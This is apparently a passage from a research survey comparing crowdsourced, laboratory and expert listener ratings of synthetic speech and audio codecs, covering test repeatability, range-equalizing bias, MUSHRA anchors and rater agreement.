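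A pooled test needs to draw listeners separately within each source, so that every resampled dataset keeps the original mix of crowd workers and experts. Each resampled dataset also gives a ranking of the systems, and the share of these rankings in which two systems change places is easier for a developer to use than a p-value. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar measure for AI systems in general, the average rank correlation between the ranking from all annotators and the rankings from random subsets of them. Because the subsets are drawn from the full set, this measure will tend to overstate how well a ranking would hold up with entirely new raters, for the reason Cumlin gives.

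If several people rate the same clip, their scores are correlated because the clip is easy or hard, and a standard error clustered by listener alone ignores that. This problem did not arise in the tests of Camp and colleagues, where each clip had one rating. For tests with several ratings per clip, they call mixed-effects models with random effects for both listeners and clips promising, but leave them to future work. The analysis of *LILAC* uses such a model. Its test had forty listeners but only nine clips, and more listeners would not have shown how the codecs perform on other clips.

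## The same test repeated with new crowds and in the laboratory

A gap between crowd and expert scores is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores differ between groups of non-experts. One way to measure this is to repeat a crowd test with new workers from the same platform. The recordings, the question and the kind of rater stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from chance or drift over time. Another way is to play the same recordings to naive listeners in a laboratory.

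The laboratory comparison is meant to change the listening conditions but not the listeners' expertise. In practice it also changes who is listening, because a university laboratory recruits students and a Swiss laboratory recruits Swiss listeners, while a platform supplies whichever workers are online. The comparison also needs a repeat of the crowd test, to show how much scores vary from one crowd to another. If two crowds from the same platform differ by a tenth of a point, a gap of that size between crowd and laboratory is not evidence that the laboratory gives different results.

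### One crowd after another

Naderi and Cutler built a toolkit that runs P.808 tests on MTurk, and checked it by running the same test on five days with different workers each day. The workers rated 700 clips of noisy speech, both unprocessed and processed by each of four noise-suppression models. About 89 people took part each day, and the target was five votes per clip, or about 3,500 votes per model each day.

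From one day to another, the average scores of the five versions correlated at 0.994. The intraclass correlation (ICC), in the form that counts differences in level as error, was only 0.719. It rose to 0.907 when Naderi and Cutler subtracted each day's score for the unprocessed speech from the scores of the models. Most of the variation between days therefore came from some days' workers rating everything higher. The best and worst versions were only about half a point apart, so shifts of roughly a tenth of a point between days would be enough to lower the ICC to 0.72.

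Despite the correlation of 0.994, the ranking of the models varied slightly from day to day. One model came first and another came last on all five days. The two in the middle were never more than 0.03 apart. One led on the first and fourth days, the other led on the second and fifth, and they tied on the third, so 3,500 votes a day were not enough to rank them consistently. The average Spearman correlation was 0.94, and it reached 1.00 after a transformation meant for tests with few systems, which fits the view that the two models were tied.

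Subtracting the score for the unprocessed speech passes any error in that score to every model's result. Averaged over the four models, the measured improvement was 0.36 points on the first day and about 0.29 on the fourth, so it would have met a requirement of a third of a point only on the first day.

Camp and colleagues at Google reran text-to-speech tests in seven languages, and a typical MOS moved by 0.068. The first runs took place from September 2021 to September 2022, and the second in October and November 2022. The average score changed by 0.015 ± 0.021 between them, so listeners had not become noticeably harsher. Some listeners may have taken part in both runs, since nothing prevented it. Direct A/B tests of two similar systems were more repeatable than pairs of separate MOS tests. Preference scores from the two runs correlated at 0.975, compared with 0.835 for differences between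 MOS values.

The number of responses needed for a stable result depends on where the raters are recruited. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, a test of four codecs needed about 15 responses per item on Prolific and about 25 on MTurk to give stable scores when repeated several months later.

### Crowd workers and ordinary listeners in the laboratory

*Evaluating Speech Synthesis Intelligibility using Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Wolters, Isaac and Renals, 2010) compared how well MTurk workers and students understood synthetic speech, rather than how they rated it. Participants typed out fifty sentences that were grammatical but meaningless, so they could not guess a word from its neighbours. Each person heard one of four synthetic voices, made with an older or a newer method from recordings of an American or a British speaker. The 20 students listened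 over headphones in a quiet meeting room, and the 159 workers listened wherever they were. The workers' average word error rate was 0.20 and the students' was 0.13. Workers who described themselves as students scored 0.19, so student status does not explain the gap.

Despite making more errors, the workers separated the voices better than the students did. Both groups found the newer British voice easier to understand than the older one, but only the workers showed a clear difference between the two American voices. This is mostly because about forty workers but only five students heard each voice, so a few students who struggled with the newer American voice were enough to hide its advantage. Wolters and colleagues concluded that a crowd is good enough for comparing systems but not for finding out whether people can understand a voice perfectly. Their laboratory group was so small, though,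 that repeating the test with another group that size might have given a different result.

In 2011 Ribeiro and colleagues published CrowdMOS, a tool for collecting opinion scores from online workers. They compared its results with laboratory scores and ran it twice. Naderi and Cutler later listed it with five other such tools, of which only one had been checked against laboratory scores and none had been run a second time. CrowdMOS did not test workers' hearing or surroundings. The ITU's P.808, first issued in 2018, asks for both tests.

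For the main check of their P.808 toolkit, Naderi and Cutler used Supplement 23, a collection of recordings that the ITU had published with laboratory scores. It contains 200 files of English speech sent through a telephone codec under 50 conditions, each a particular kind and strength of transmission fault. The laboratory had 96 votes per condition and MTurk workers supplied about 260, so Naderi and Cutler drew 96 of the workers' votes per condition at random, repeated this ten times, and averaged the results.

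Naderi and colleagues had crowd workers rate three sets of recordings from the competition behind P.863, an ITU standard for predicting speech quality by computer. Americans on MTurk rated the British English set, mostly German workers on Clickworker rated the set in German with Swiss pronunciation, and workers on Microworkers rated the American English set.

In *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing*, Naderi and Cutler (2020) extended the toolkit to another ITU test, P.835, in which listeners separately score the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. They compared crowd and laboratory scores on twelve reference conditions, with about 86 crowd votes for each.

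| Recordings | Conditions | Pearson | Spearman | RMSE | RMSE after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone codec (Supplement 23) | 50 | 0.954 | 0.923 | 0.237 | 0.214 |
| British English (P.863) | 48 | – | 0.971 | 0.485 | 0.169 |
| Swiss German (P.863) | 50 | – | 0.891 | 0.324 | 0.316 |
| American English (P.863) | 72 | – | 0.931 | 0.320 | 0.318 |
| Noise suppression: speech | 12 | 0.925 | – | 0.734 | – |
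| Noise suppression: background | 12 | 0.984 | – | 0.507 | – |
| Noise suppression: overall | 12 | 0.974 | – | 0.330 | – |

The correlations between crowd and laboratory scores are high, though even laboratories do not agree perfectly with each other. In an earlier study that Naderi and Cutler cite, four P.835 tests in three laboratories correlated above 0.97. The crowd matches the laboratory about as well as one laboratory matches another on background noise and overall quality, but less well on the speech itself. The wide range of quality in the test raises all these correlations. The twelve noise conditions deliberately run from clean speech to speech with equally loud noise, and any attentive listener can put most of them in order.

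The results in the error column are more mixed. For the British set, a developer could use laboratory scores for a few conditions to convert the rest of the crowd's scores to the laboratory scale. That would not work for the Swiss German and American sets, because the crowd scored some conditions higher than the laboratory and others lower.

Some of that scatter is due to chance. Based on the confidence intervals that Naderi and colleagues give for the two kinds of test, random variation in the votes would by itself produce an estimated RMSE of about 0.08 for the British set, 0.11 for the Swiss German and 0.10 for the American. The errors left after mapping are two to three times as large. The intervals treat every vote as independent, so the true error from chance is higher than these estimates, but it would have to be about three times as high to explain the Swiss German and American results.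 More probably, the crowd and the laboratory listeners heard certain faults differently.

The Swiss German set had the lowest correlation. Its laboratory listeners were in Switzerland, while 90.6% of the crowd workers lived in Germany, and Naderi and colleagues suggest that small differences in language or in the quality they were used to may have affected the workers' scores. This is plausible, but American workers rated the British set and its correlation was the highest of the three, which counts against a simple version of the explanation. The sets also differed in platform and in how strictly the researchers screened workers, and three sets are too few to separate these causes.

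The noise-suppression test has the largest errors in the table. On the speech scale, the crowd's scores typically differed from the laboratory's by 0.73, several times the confidence interval of either group. Naderi and Cutler did not fit a mapping between the two sets of scores, but with a Pearson correlation of 0.925, even the best linear mapping would leave an error of 0.38 times the standard deviation of the laboratory scores. If that standard deviation were 1.2, as it might be for conditions that cover the whole scale, the remaining error would be almost half a point. The speech scale also matters more to overall quality than the background noise scale. When Naderi and Cutler predicted overall quality from the two scores, using systems from a 2021 competition, speech had a weight of 0.644 and background noise 0.452.

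### How many votes, how many listeners

Naderi and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how many votes a crowd test needs. They randomly drew between 10 and 200 votes per condition from those collected, repeated the draw 250 times for each number of votes, and compared the averages with the laboratory's. Gains in agreement with the laboratory flattened between 60 and 100 votes, and they recommend at least 60. For the Swiss German set, their fitted curve gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with 10 votes, 0.88 with 60 and 0.89 with 200.

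The curve flattens partly because of the method. The simulation drew votes from a fixed pool, with about 102 votes per condition for that set, so the curve was bound to level off near the whole pool's result of 0.891. The simulation is good evidence that a developer could have stopped collecting votes earlier and learned the same thing, but it cannot show what a hundred new workers would have added. Sixty votes are also better suited to comparing telephone faults that cover the whole scale than to comparing systems of similar quality. With 60 votes, the 95% confidence interval is nearly 0.4 points wide, so the test can only distinguish systems that differ by about 0.28 points or more.

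Wester and colleagues reviewed the papers on synthetic speech at Interspeech 2014, a large speech conference, and found that more than 60% drew conclusions from fewer than 20 listeners. To see whether this matters, they resampled the naturalness ratings from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, drawing groups of increasing size, a thousand times at each size. They compared each group's ranking of the eleven entries, one of which was natural speech, with the ranking from all 194 participants. With 30 of the paid listeners in booths, the rank correlation passed 0.98. The remaining instability came from two pairs of systems that often swapped places. They recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 judgements per system.

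The same data allow an informal comparison of paid listeners in the laboratory with online volunteers at home. For any given number of listeners, the volunteers' naturalness ratings separated fewer pairs of systems, and their rankings correlated less well with the final one. Wester and colleagues suspect that poor equipment or impaired hearing hid the subtler faults. Some volunteers may not have been native speakers, which could have had the same effect. Because the volunteers resemble a crowd more than the paid listeners do, they advise collecting "significantly more data and listeners" than the minimum for crowdsourced tests.

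Not all studies follow that advice. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), a collection of ratings for codecs and text-to-speech across English accents, contains 19,600 sets of scores from 25 crowdsourced listeners, each of whom judged 784 samples. The ratings therefore reflect the habits of only 25 people, 19 of whom reported an American accent.

### The effect of the other systems in the test

In the five-day repeat and all the laboratory comparisons above, both groups heard the same recordings. This keeps the quality of the other recordings in the test constant, which is one of the strongest influences on a MOS. Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, which researchers call range-equalizing bias.

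Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this bias using BVCC. In that dataset, 304 listeners had rated 187 systems from more than a decade of speech synthesis in a single test. Cooper and Yamagishi then ran four new tests on smaller and smaller groups of the best systems, down to the top 11, and no listener could take part in more than one. The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024 later used the ratings from these new tests.

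In the original test, none of the top 11 systems received a single rating of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, many gave 1s. The system that came last of the 11, an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, dropped 1.28 points from its original score. Little of this drop comes from having selected the top scorers. That selection favours systems that were lucky the first time, but each system had 304 ratings from different people, so luck could account for only about a tenth of a point. Listeners used more of the scale in the new test but still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

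Narrowing the set of systems made the test more sensitive. Of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems, the original test showed a statistically significant difference in 2, and the narrowest test showed one in 25. However, the scores no longer mean the same thing as in the original test. The ranking also changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.31 between the original and final rankings of the 11 systems. Nearly all of the changes involved systems that the original test had not separated, and the two pairs it had separated kept their order.

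Old systems show the same effect when listeners rate them again beside newer ones. In the 2021 re-rating of past challenge entries for BVCC, the rankings within each challenge correlated strongly with the original results, but the old systems scored lower than they had the first time. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) re-rated three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge together with four modern neural ones. The old systems scored a full point lower and stayed in the same order, but Cooper and Yamagishi point out that a difference between two of them that had been significant in 2013 no longer was. The better systems had pushed the old systems' scores together at the lower end of the scale.

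Two explanations fit these drops. Listeners may be judging the old voices against the better ones in the same test, or they may have grown used to better voices in daily life. The Google reruns are some evidence against the second explanation, since scores barely moved in a year. Each of those MOS tests contained a single system, so comparison with better systems could not have lowered the scores. But what listeners are used to could still change over the nine years between the 2013 challenge and its re-rating. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* summarises four later experiments by Le Maguer and colleagues, which confirm that scores move with the quality of the other systems in the test.

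Cooper and Yamagishi use Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system, to illustrate the practical problem. Its developers reported a MOS of 4.53 in 2018, while other teams reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The listeners, sentences and training data all differed, so nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to better competitors. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) draws the strict conclusion that a MOS compared with one from another listening test "is misleading and should be ignored".

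Comparisons of experts with a crowd can have the same error. Suppose a company has a crowd rate twenty voices and then asks specialists to rate only the best five. The specialists will probably give lower scores, by as much as a point for the weakest of the five, even if they perceive the voices exactly as the crowd did. Unless both groups rate the same set, the effect of changing the set will look like stricter judgment by the experts.

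Fixed reference points make a system's score depend less on the other systems in the test. The ADAPT summary recommends MUSHRA, which includes a hidden reference and anchors. But Cooper and Yamagishi describe earlier experiments in which MUSHRA scores shifted with the proportion of good and bad systems, even when the anchors stayed the same. *MUSHRA–1S* (2025) tests one system at a time alongside a fixed reference and a fixed anchor, so no other system can affect its score. *MlCodecTestBattery* (2026), a draft set of tests for neural codecs, adopts this design partly because it avoids the difficulty of merging results from separate tests, and partly because it tires listeners less, particularly non-experts.

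### Systems close to human speech

Most of the evidence for agreement between crowds and laboratories comes from tests of telephone faults and noise, with systems spread across the whole quality scale. Speech synthesis systems now score near the top of that scale. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) examined 20 text-to-speech systems released between 2022 and 2024. In their developers' own tests, three of these had scored about the same as real speech, and four had scored higher. Minixhofer and colleagues had 200 Prolific listeners, all native speakers from Britain or the United States, rate every system under the same conditions. Real recordings averaged 3.70 and the best system 3.41, so none of the 20 matched human speech by MOS.

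The listeners also compared each system directly with a real recording on a scale from −3 to +3. Across all 20 systems, the rankings from MOS and direct comparison agree fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.88 based on the published averages. The same five systems lead by either method, but the correlation within those five is only 0.5. The system with the best MOS ranks third in direct comparison. Vevo ranks first, scoring 0.08 above real speech with a margin of error of 0.18, so the two are indistinguishable. The same people gave both sets of scores, so the disagreement comes from the task or from chance.

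If the published margins are 95% confidence intervals, sampling error alone would give the top five systems' MOS averages a standard deviation of about 0.07, which matches the actual figure. The MOS test therefore gives no evidence that a second crowd would rank them in the same order. For direct comparisons, sampling error would produce a standard deviation of about 0.09, but the actual one is 0.19, so at least some of those differences should appear again in a repeat. Five systems are a small sample, but the result agrees with the Google reruns, where A/B results were more repeatable than MOS results for systems of similar quality. Minixhofer and colleagues ran their test once, with one crowd. A rerun in a laboratory would show whether quiet rooms and good headphones help listeners tell the top systems apart.

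A more recent study changed the raters and instructions rather than strictly repeating a test. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), native English and Japanese listeners followed several different instructions to rate the naturalness of four systems that rebuild recorded speech. MOS levels varied with the instruction, but the ranking of the four systems stayed largely the same across both groups. Some instructions made the gaps between systems much smaller, so the test's ability to separate good systems depended on how the researchers framed the task.

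## Experts and crowd workers rating the same recordings

Few researchers publish expert and crowd ratings of the same recordings. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, one reason is that the most readily available experts are often the developers of the system being tested. Because these developers are biased, most papers report only naive listeners' general impressions. Existing comparisons use "expert" for very different people, including audio specialists at a codec company, music students after two weeks of training, speech researchers recruited through mailing lists, and a doctor who treats voice disorders. In *AudioEval* (2025), a collection of ratings for sound that models generate from text descriptions, the experts had formal education in music performance or teaching. Results from one of these groups are weak evidence about the others.

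### Codecs rated by engineers and two crowds

In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, three researchers at Cisco gave the same MUSHRA test to in-house experts, MTurk workers and Prolific workers. Listeners compared four codecs on 40 clean recordings of English speech by men, women and children, averaging about 6.4 seconds. Two of the codecs, EnCodec and Cisco's own Webex AI Codec, are neural and ran at 6 kilobits per second. The other two, Opus at 16 kilobits per second and EVS at 6, use conventional signal processing.

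The researchers used Opus at 6 kilobits per second as the anchor instead of a recording without its high frequencies. Participants in a pilot had found it hard to weigh missing high frequencies against the different faults that codecs introduce. The experts listened in a quiet place on wired headphones and gave four to six votes per file. Each crowd took the test twice, several months apart.

| Groups compared | Pearson | Spearman |
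|---|---|---|
| Experts and Prolific, first run | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Experts and Prolific, second run | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Experts and MTurk, first run | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Experts and MTurk, second run | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Prolific, first and second run | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| MTurk, first and second run | 0.99 | 0.94 |

These correlations compare average scores recording by recording, which is a harder test than comparing whole codecs. All three groups ranked the four codecs in the same order, and the Prolific scores were also close to the experts'. The MTurk scores clustered near the top of the scale and differed most from the experts' for codecs of middling quality, such as EVS and the Webex codec. MTurk workers reproduced their own scores almost perfectly when they repeated the test, but their scores differed from the experts' both times.

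Part of the gap between MTurk and the experts is a real difference in how the two groups scored, which more MTurk workers would not remove. Two MTurk runs correlate at 0.99, so an MTurk average has a reliability of about 0.99, and by the same reasoning a Prolific average has about 0.98. Nobody repeated the expert test, but its reliability was probably at least 0.92, because a noisier panel could not be expected to correlate with Prolific at 0.95 ($0.95^2/0.98 \approx 0.92$). A panel that reliable could correlate with MTurk at 0.95 or more if the two groups held the same opinions, but the observed correlations were 0.89 and 0.90.

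MTurk workers seem to have ordered the recordings nearly as well as Prolific workers did but used the scale differently. MTurk trails Prolific by 0.05 or 0.06 on Pearson correlation but by only 0.02 on Spearman. When scores bunch at the top of the scale, the relationship between two sets of scores becomes curved, which lowers Pearson, but the order can stay the same, which leaves Spearman unchanged. A first-order mapping cannot correct for a curve, so a developer who wanted MTurk scores on the expert scale would need a curved mapping and expert ratings across the whole range to fit it.

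Workers on both platforms took the same hearing test, but the researchers filtered for first language and reported hearing only on Prolific. The difference in scores between the platforms could come from these filters, the people each platform attracts, or both.

The expert ratings also have weaknesses. Four to six votes per file could come from as few as six people, so one expert's habits could affect every codec's average. The experts worked for the company that makes one of the codecs and may have known its sound. The crowds did not know its sound and still produced the same ranking, which is somewhat reassuring. But there are only 24 ways to order four codecs, so a matching order is weaker evidence than the correlations. The researchers do not state whether the correlations include the hidden reference and the anchor. If so, the correlations overstate how well the two groups agree on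 the codecs, because almost everyone scores the original high and the anchor low.

Even so, a developer who cannot afford experts loses much less by using a crowd than by using software. The Cisco researchers added two more codec versions and compared six automatic measures with the Prolific scores. The best, SCOREQ, had an absolute correlation of 0.80 with those scores. PESQ, a long-established measure, reached 0.69 overall and only 0.58 on neural codecs.

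### Experienced and inexperienced listeners

In the Cisco comparison, the groups of listeners differed in expertise, equipment and surroundings. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* comes closer to isolating expertise, because professionals and students took the same test in acoustically treated rooms on the same model of headphones. The 16 students had two to two and a half years of audio experience on average, compared with 12.7 years for the 26 professionals. The typical professional had taken ten MUSHRA tests before, while the typical student had taken none.

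The students trained for two weeks. In the first of three group sessions they heard obvious coding faults, in the second they compared uncompressed audio with medium- and high-quality versions, and in the third they studied the specific faults the test would contain. Each then had an individual session with the test software. In the test, every listener gave 240 scores, rating eight versions in each of 30 trials. The sounds were mostly music and film soundtracks with dialogue, not the clean speech of a typical codec test.

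The students gave slightly higher scores than the professionals but told the quality levels apart just as consistently. Two weeks of training made up for most of a decade's difference in experience, at least for faults that the researchers chose to cover the whole quality scale. Faults close to the limit of hearing would be a harder test of the students.

The word "anchors" in the training mattered more. The instructor played the students two recordings without high frequencies, but called them "anchors" to only eight of the students and gave the other eight no label. The first group then scored the anchors more than ten points lower than the same kind of recording when it was one of the versions under test. The second group and the professionals scored it about the same in both roles. Both student groups were equally good at hearing faults.

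This complicates the use of anchors to put two panels' scores on one scale. If one panel has learned to place anchors at the bottom and the other has not, a correction fitted to the anchors will shift every other score by the wrong amount. Combining expert and crowd scores this way requires giving both groups the same instructions, including the same description of the anchors.

The Cisco paper reviews two earlier MUSHRA studies with similar results: a 2013 study by Schinkel-Bielefeld, Lotze and Nagel of experienced and inexperienced listeners, and a 2016 study by Cartwright and colleagues of crowdsourced tests. Experts and non-experts ranked systems in largely the same order, but non-experts gave clearly higher scores, with a ceiling effect for the best systems. The 2013 study also found that inexperienced listeners less often used the looping control, which replays a short stretch of sound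 so the listener can check it for faults.

The looping result suggests an explanation for the higher scores. A listener who misses a fault has no reason to score the codec below the original. Suppose a faint ringing earns 70 from everyone who hears it and 100 from everyone who doesn't. If 5% of experts miss it, their average is 71.5, and if 40% of crowd workers miss it, theirs is 82. A gross fault that everybody hears and scores at 30 averages 30 in both groups. Crowd scores would then exceed expert scores most where the faults are subtle, and both groups would rank the codecs in the same order unless one codec's fault was much easier to hear than another's. In that case, the crowd could rate a codec with a subtle but irritating fault above one with a mild but obvious fault, even though the experts ranked them the other way.

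### Seven questions about the same clips

In a MUSHRA test, listeners give each recording a single quality rating, but engineers often want to know what is wrong with it. Naderi, Cutler and Ristea (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, built a test for MTurk with seven five-point scales. They took four from the ITU's P.804 standard: noisiness, loudness, discontinuity (choppy or broken speech) and coloration (a change in a voice's tone that makes it sound thin, muffled or distant). They added reverberation, speech signal quality and overall quality. They printed three everyday adjectives, mostly suggested by participants in earlier studies, under each end of the first five scales.

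To test repeatability, the researchers ran five crowd tests on separate days with different workers. Each test covered 950 clips, consisting of 50 degraded recordings and versions of each processed by 18 speech enhancement models. In a separate experiment, expert listeners rated 20 of the degraded recordings and versions of each processed by nine of the models. The table gives Pearson correlations, with the range over the nine pairs of crowd runs that the paper reports.

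| Scale | Crowd runs, by clip | Experts and crowd, by clip | Crowd runs, by system | Experts and crowd, by system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.776–0.898 | 0.842 | 0.963–0.988 | 0.991 |
| Speech signal | 0.760–0.876 | 0.795 | 0.954–0.982 | 0.966 |
| Noisiness | 0.580–0.785 | 0.731 | 0.954–0.986 | 0.972 |
| Loudness | 0.584–0.773 | 0.718 | 0.945–0.971 | 0.928 |
| Discontinuity | 0.716–0.850 | 0.687 | 0.898–0.975 | 0.919 |
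| Reverberation | 0.584–0.739 | 0.584 | 0.926–0.972 | 0.817 |
| Coloration | 0.590–0.779 | 0.485 | 0.889–0.961 | 0.487 |

On overall quality, speech signal, noisiness and loudness, the experts agreed with the crowd about individual clips as well as one crowd agreed with another. Their agreement with the crowd on reverberation was at the bottom of the range found between crowds. On discontinuity it was just below that range, and on coloration it was well outside it.

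The system-level Pearson correlation of 0.991 for overall quality overstates how closely experts and crowd workers agreed on the ranking. The Spearman correlation for the same ten versions (nine models and the unprocessed speech) was 0.842. If there were no ties, the squared differences between the two groups' ranks add up to 26. The total would be at most 10 if no rank differed by more than one place, so some differed by two or more. Several of the ten versions were probably close in quality, and the wide gaps between the rest were enough to produce a Pearson correlation near 1.

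Naderi and colleagues examined the two weakest scales and found that the experts disagreed with one another. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average of the expert panel was 0.267 for coloration and 0.256 for reverberation. These values appear too low to serve as the panel's reliability in the noise-ceiling formula, because the ceilings they give are below the observed correlations between the experts and the crowd. If the crowd's reliability is the average correlation between its runs, 0.68 for coloration, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.267 \times 0.68}$, or about 0.43, but the observed correlation was 0.485. For reverberation, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.41, and the observed correlation was 0.584.

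The ICC is the wrong input because it is the agreement form. An expert who marks every clip a point lower than the others reduces it but leaves the panel's correlation with the crowd unchanged. The ceiling formula needs the consistency form. Suppose four experts rate every clip, with a variance of 0.10 between clips, 0.80 between experts and 0.30 for everything else. The two forms for the panel's average are

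$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.80/4 + 0.30/4} = 0.27 \qquad \frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.30/4} = 0.57$$

The agreement form matches the published value for coloration, but the consistency form gives a ceiling of 0.62 rather than 0.43. These variances are invented, and others would fit the published value equally well. Finding the true ceiling would require the experts' individual ratings.

The published correlations between the experts and the crowd imply that the expert panel's consistency was at least roughly 0.35 for coloration and 0.52 for reverberation, allowing for chance variation. The experts therefore probably ranked the clips by reverberation about twice as reliably as the ICC suggests, but disagreed about which score a given amount of reverberation deserved.

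Range restriction, where the rated items differ little from one another, can also lower an ICC. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), which concerns written research analyses, reports an ICC of −0.15 between two experts whose scores differed by only 0.67 points on average. If most of the enhanced recordings had similar coloration, range restriction could have lowered the ICC here too.

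Noise in single votes does not explain the coloration result, though. Averaging over 20 clips raised the correlation between experts and crowd from 0.584 to 0.817 for reverberation, but only from 0.485 to 0.487 for coloration. With ten systems, the approximate 95% interval for the coloration correlation is wide, from −0.21 to 0.86, but even its upper end is below the lowest correlation between two crowd runs. The workers agreed with each other on what they called coloration, while the experts on average meant something else by the term, or several different things.

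When rating coloration, the workers may have been judging general speech quality. Naderi and colleagues found that coloration and speech signal loaded heavily on the same factor in the crowd's ratings, as would be expected if workers used "muffled" and "thin" to mean "bad". Coloration also had the largest total effect on overall quality of any scale. An engineer who used the crowd's ratings to diagnose problems would therefore give priority to tonal balance, even though coloration was the scale on which the experts and the crowd agreed least.

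Naderi and colleagues plan to improve the training and the wording of the scales so that crowd workers' ratings of coloration and reverberation come closer to the experts'. For coloration, it would make sense to first get the experts to apply the scale in the same way. Until they do, better training can only bring the crowd closer to an average of conflicting opinions.

### Listener groups in the Blizzard Challenge

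For years, the Blizzard Challenge recruited speech experts, volunteers and paid listeners for the same text-to-speech test, but its published reports mostly leave open how the groups differ. *The Blizzard Challenge 2008* (Karaiskos, King and colleagues, 2008) used answers from 120 speech experts, 360 general volunteers and 160 paid students for the English voices, and presented nearly all results for everyone combined. Only the teams that had entered systems received the analysis by listener type.

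The one difference Karaiskos and colleagues reported was that paid British undergraduates, listening on headphones in a quiet laboratory, gave lower scores than listeners in general to three systems based on hidden Markov models, a statistical method of generating speech. Only 42 undergraduates rated the voice in this comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference. The undergraduates were not experts, so the difference may reflect their listening conditions, their age or their native British English.

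When expert and volunteer ratings are combined, a year's scores depend on the mix of listeners. In 2007, 163 experts and 65 volunteers completed the English test. In 2008, after popular blogs and technology sites had mentioned the challenge, 97 experts and 181 volunteers completed it. If experts rated more strictly or more leniently than volunteers, even an unchanged system's average score would have differed between the two years.

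The same benchmark system can score differently from one year to the next. In *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*, King and Karaiskos (2009) report that a benchmark called Festival averaged 3.3 in 2008 and 2.9 in 2009, and that a second benchmark fell from 2.9 to 2.7. Both used the same English speech data in both years, and their order did not change. But the listeners, sentences and competing systems were different, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the listeners. King and Karaiskos advise against comparing absolute scores across years.

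The challenge also defined experts loosely, since listeners classified themselves. The call for listeners, reproduced in Language Log's *Blizzard Challenge* (2019), invited speech experts ("you decide if you are one!") to register on one page and everyone else on another.

By 2023 the paid listeners came from Prolific. Perrotin, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Le Challenge Blizzard 2023*, asked all participants to classify themselves. Only Prolific workers took the intelligibility test, in which listeners typed out what they heard, and 11 of the 228 called themselves speech experts. In the main quality test, about ten of the 39 self-declared experts must also have come from Prolific. Comparing "experts" with "the crowd" in these data would therefore put some of the same kind of people in both groups.

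In 2023, the recruitment channels differed clearly in one respect, the share of listeners removed from the two MUSHRA tests. Perrotin and colleagues removed listeners who gave the hidden human recording less than 80 on average, which excluded 29 of 89 Prolific workers, about a third, but only 4 of 38 volunteers, nearly all of whom called themselves experts. They removed almost nobody from either group in the MOS tests, where listeners only had to use more than two points of the scale.

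Self-declared experts also made up a larger share of listeners in the MUSHRA test (38%) than in the MOS test (11%). *MuLanTTS* (2023), Microsoft's account of its entry, reports a MOS of 4.3 against 4.4 for the human recordings, but a MUSHRA score of 0.75 against 0.94. The wider gap in the MUSHRA test probably comes mostly from hearing the system beside the human recording, but stricter ratings from the additional experts could account for some of it.

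### Engineers, a clinician and linguists

Speech specialists may hear faults that codec engineers don't listen for. Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech*, studied software that disguises patients' voices so that hospitals can share recordings. They used original and disguised recordings of 180 German speakers, 120 of whom had one of four speech or voice disorders. Four of the ten listeners counted as experts, each with at least eight years of experience. Three were speech-processing specialists and one was a phoniatrician, a doctor who treats voice and speech disorders. The six non-experts were not crowd workers, and one was a radiologist.

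Experts and non-experts were about equally good at spotting the disguised recording in a pair, with 91% and 90% accuracy. Native speakers of German were more accurate than non-native speakers (94% versus 87%).

Disguising the voice lowered a recording's quality rating by 26 points on a 100-point scale among experts and by 33 among non-experts. The experts may have penalized the disguise less because speech engineers hear processed voices every day and find them less jarring. In the codec studies, however, the non-experts were more lenient, so lack of training does not consistently raise or lower scores.

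The evidence for this difference is weaker than the published p-value of 0.008 suggests. The test treated 60 averages as independent, one for each listener in each of the six groups of speakers, but they came from only ten listeners. A t-test using one average per listener, calculated from the published means and spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.1. The listeners also agreed only modestly about which speakers were worst affected. The rank correlation between two listeners averaged 0.285, and for one pair it was 0.009.

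Only the phoniatrician rated how severe each speaker's disorder sounded, and she did not know which recordings were disguised. For three of the four disorders, her ratings of the original and disguised versions agreed closely, with weighted kappas from 0.87 to 0.94. With a single rater, these kappas measure only her own consistency, and the study doesn't show whether untrained listeners could rate severity.

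Linguists are well suited to judge synthetic speech that is clear but badly read. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists judge 860 synthetic utterances on ten yes-or-no dimensions. The researchers had planted errors, for example by moving the stress to the wrong syllable or distorting the pitch. The linguists first worked through 50 practice samples, and the researchers revised the guidelines after discussing the disagreements.

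Agreement between the linguists depended heavily on the dimension. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 for word stress and 0.77 for the accuracy of individual sounds. It was between 0.70 and 0.73 for phrase boundaries, speaking rate, voice consistency and physical plausibility. It fell to 0.66 for sentence emphasis, 0.60 for emotional tone, 0.47 for intonation and 0.46 for expressiveness. Because about half the samples for each dimension contained the error, these values imply that two linguists disagreed on about 9% of the samples for word stress and 27% for expressiveness, compared with 50% if they had guessed.

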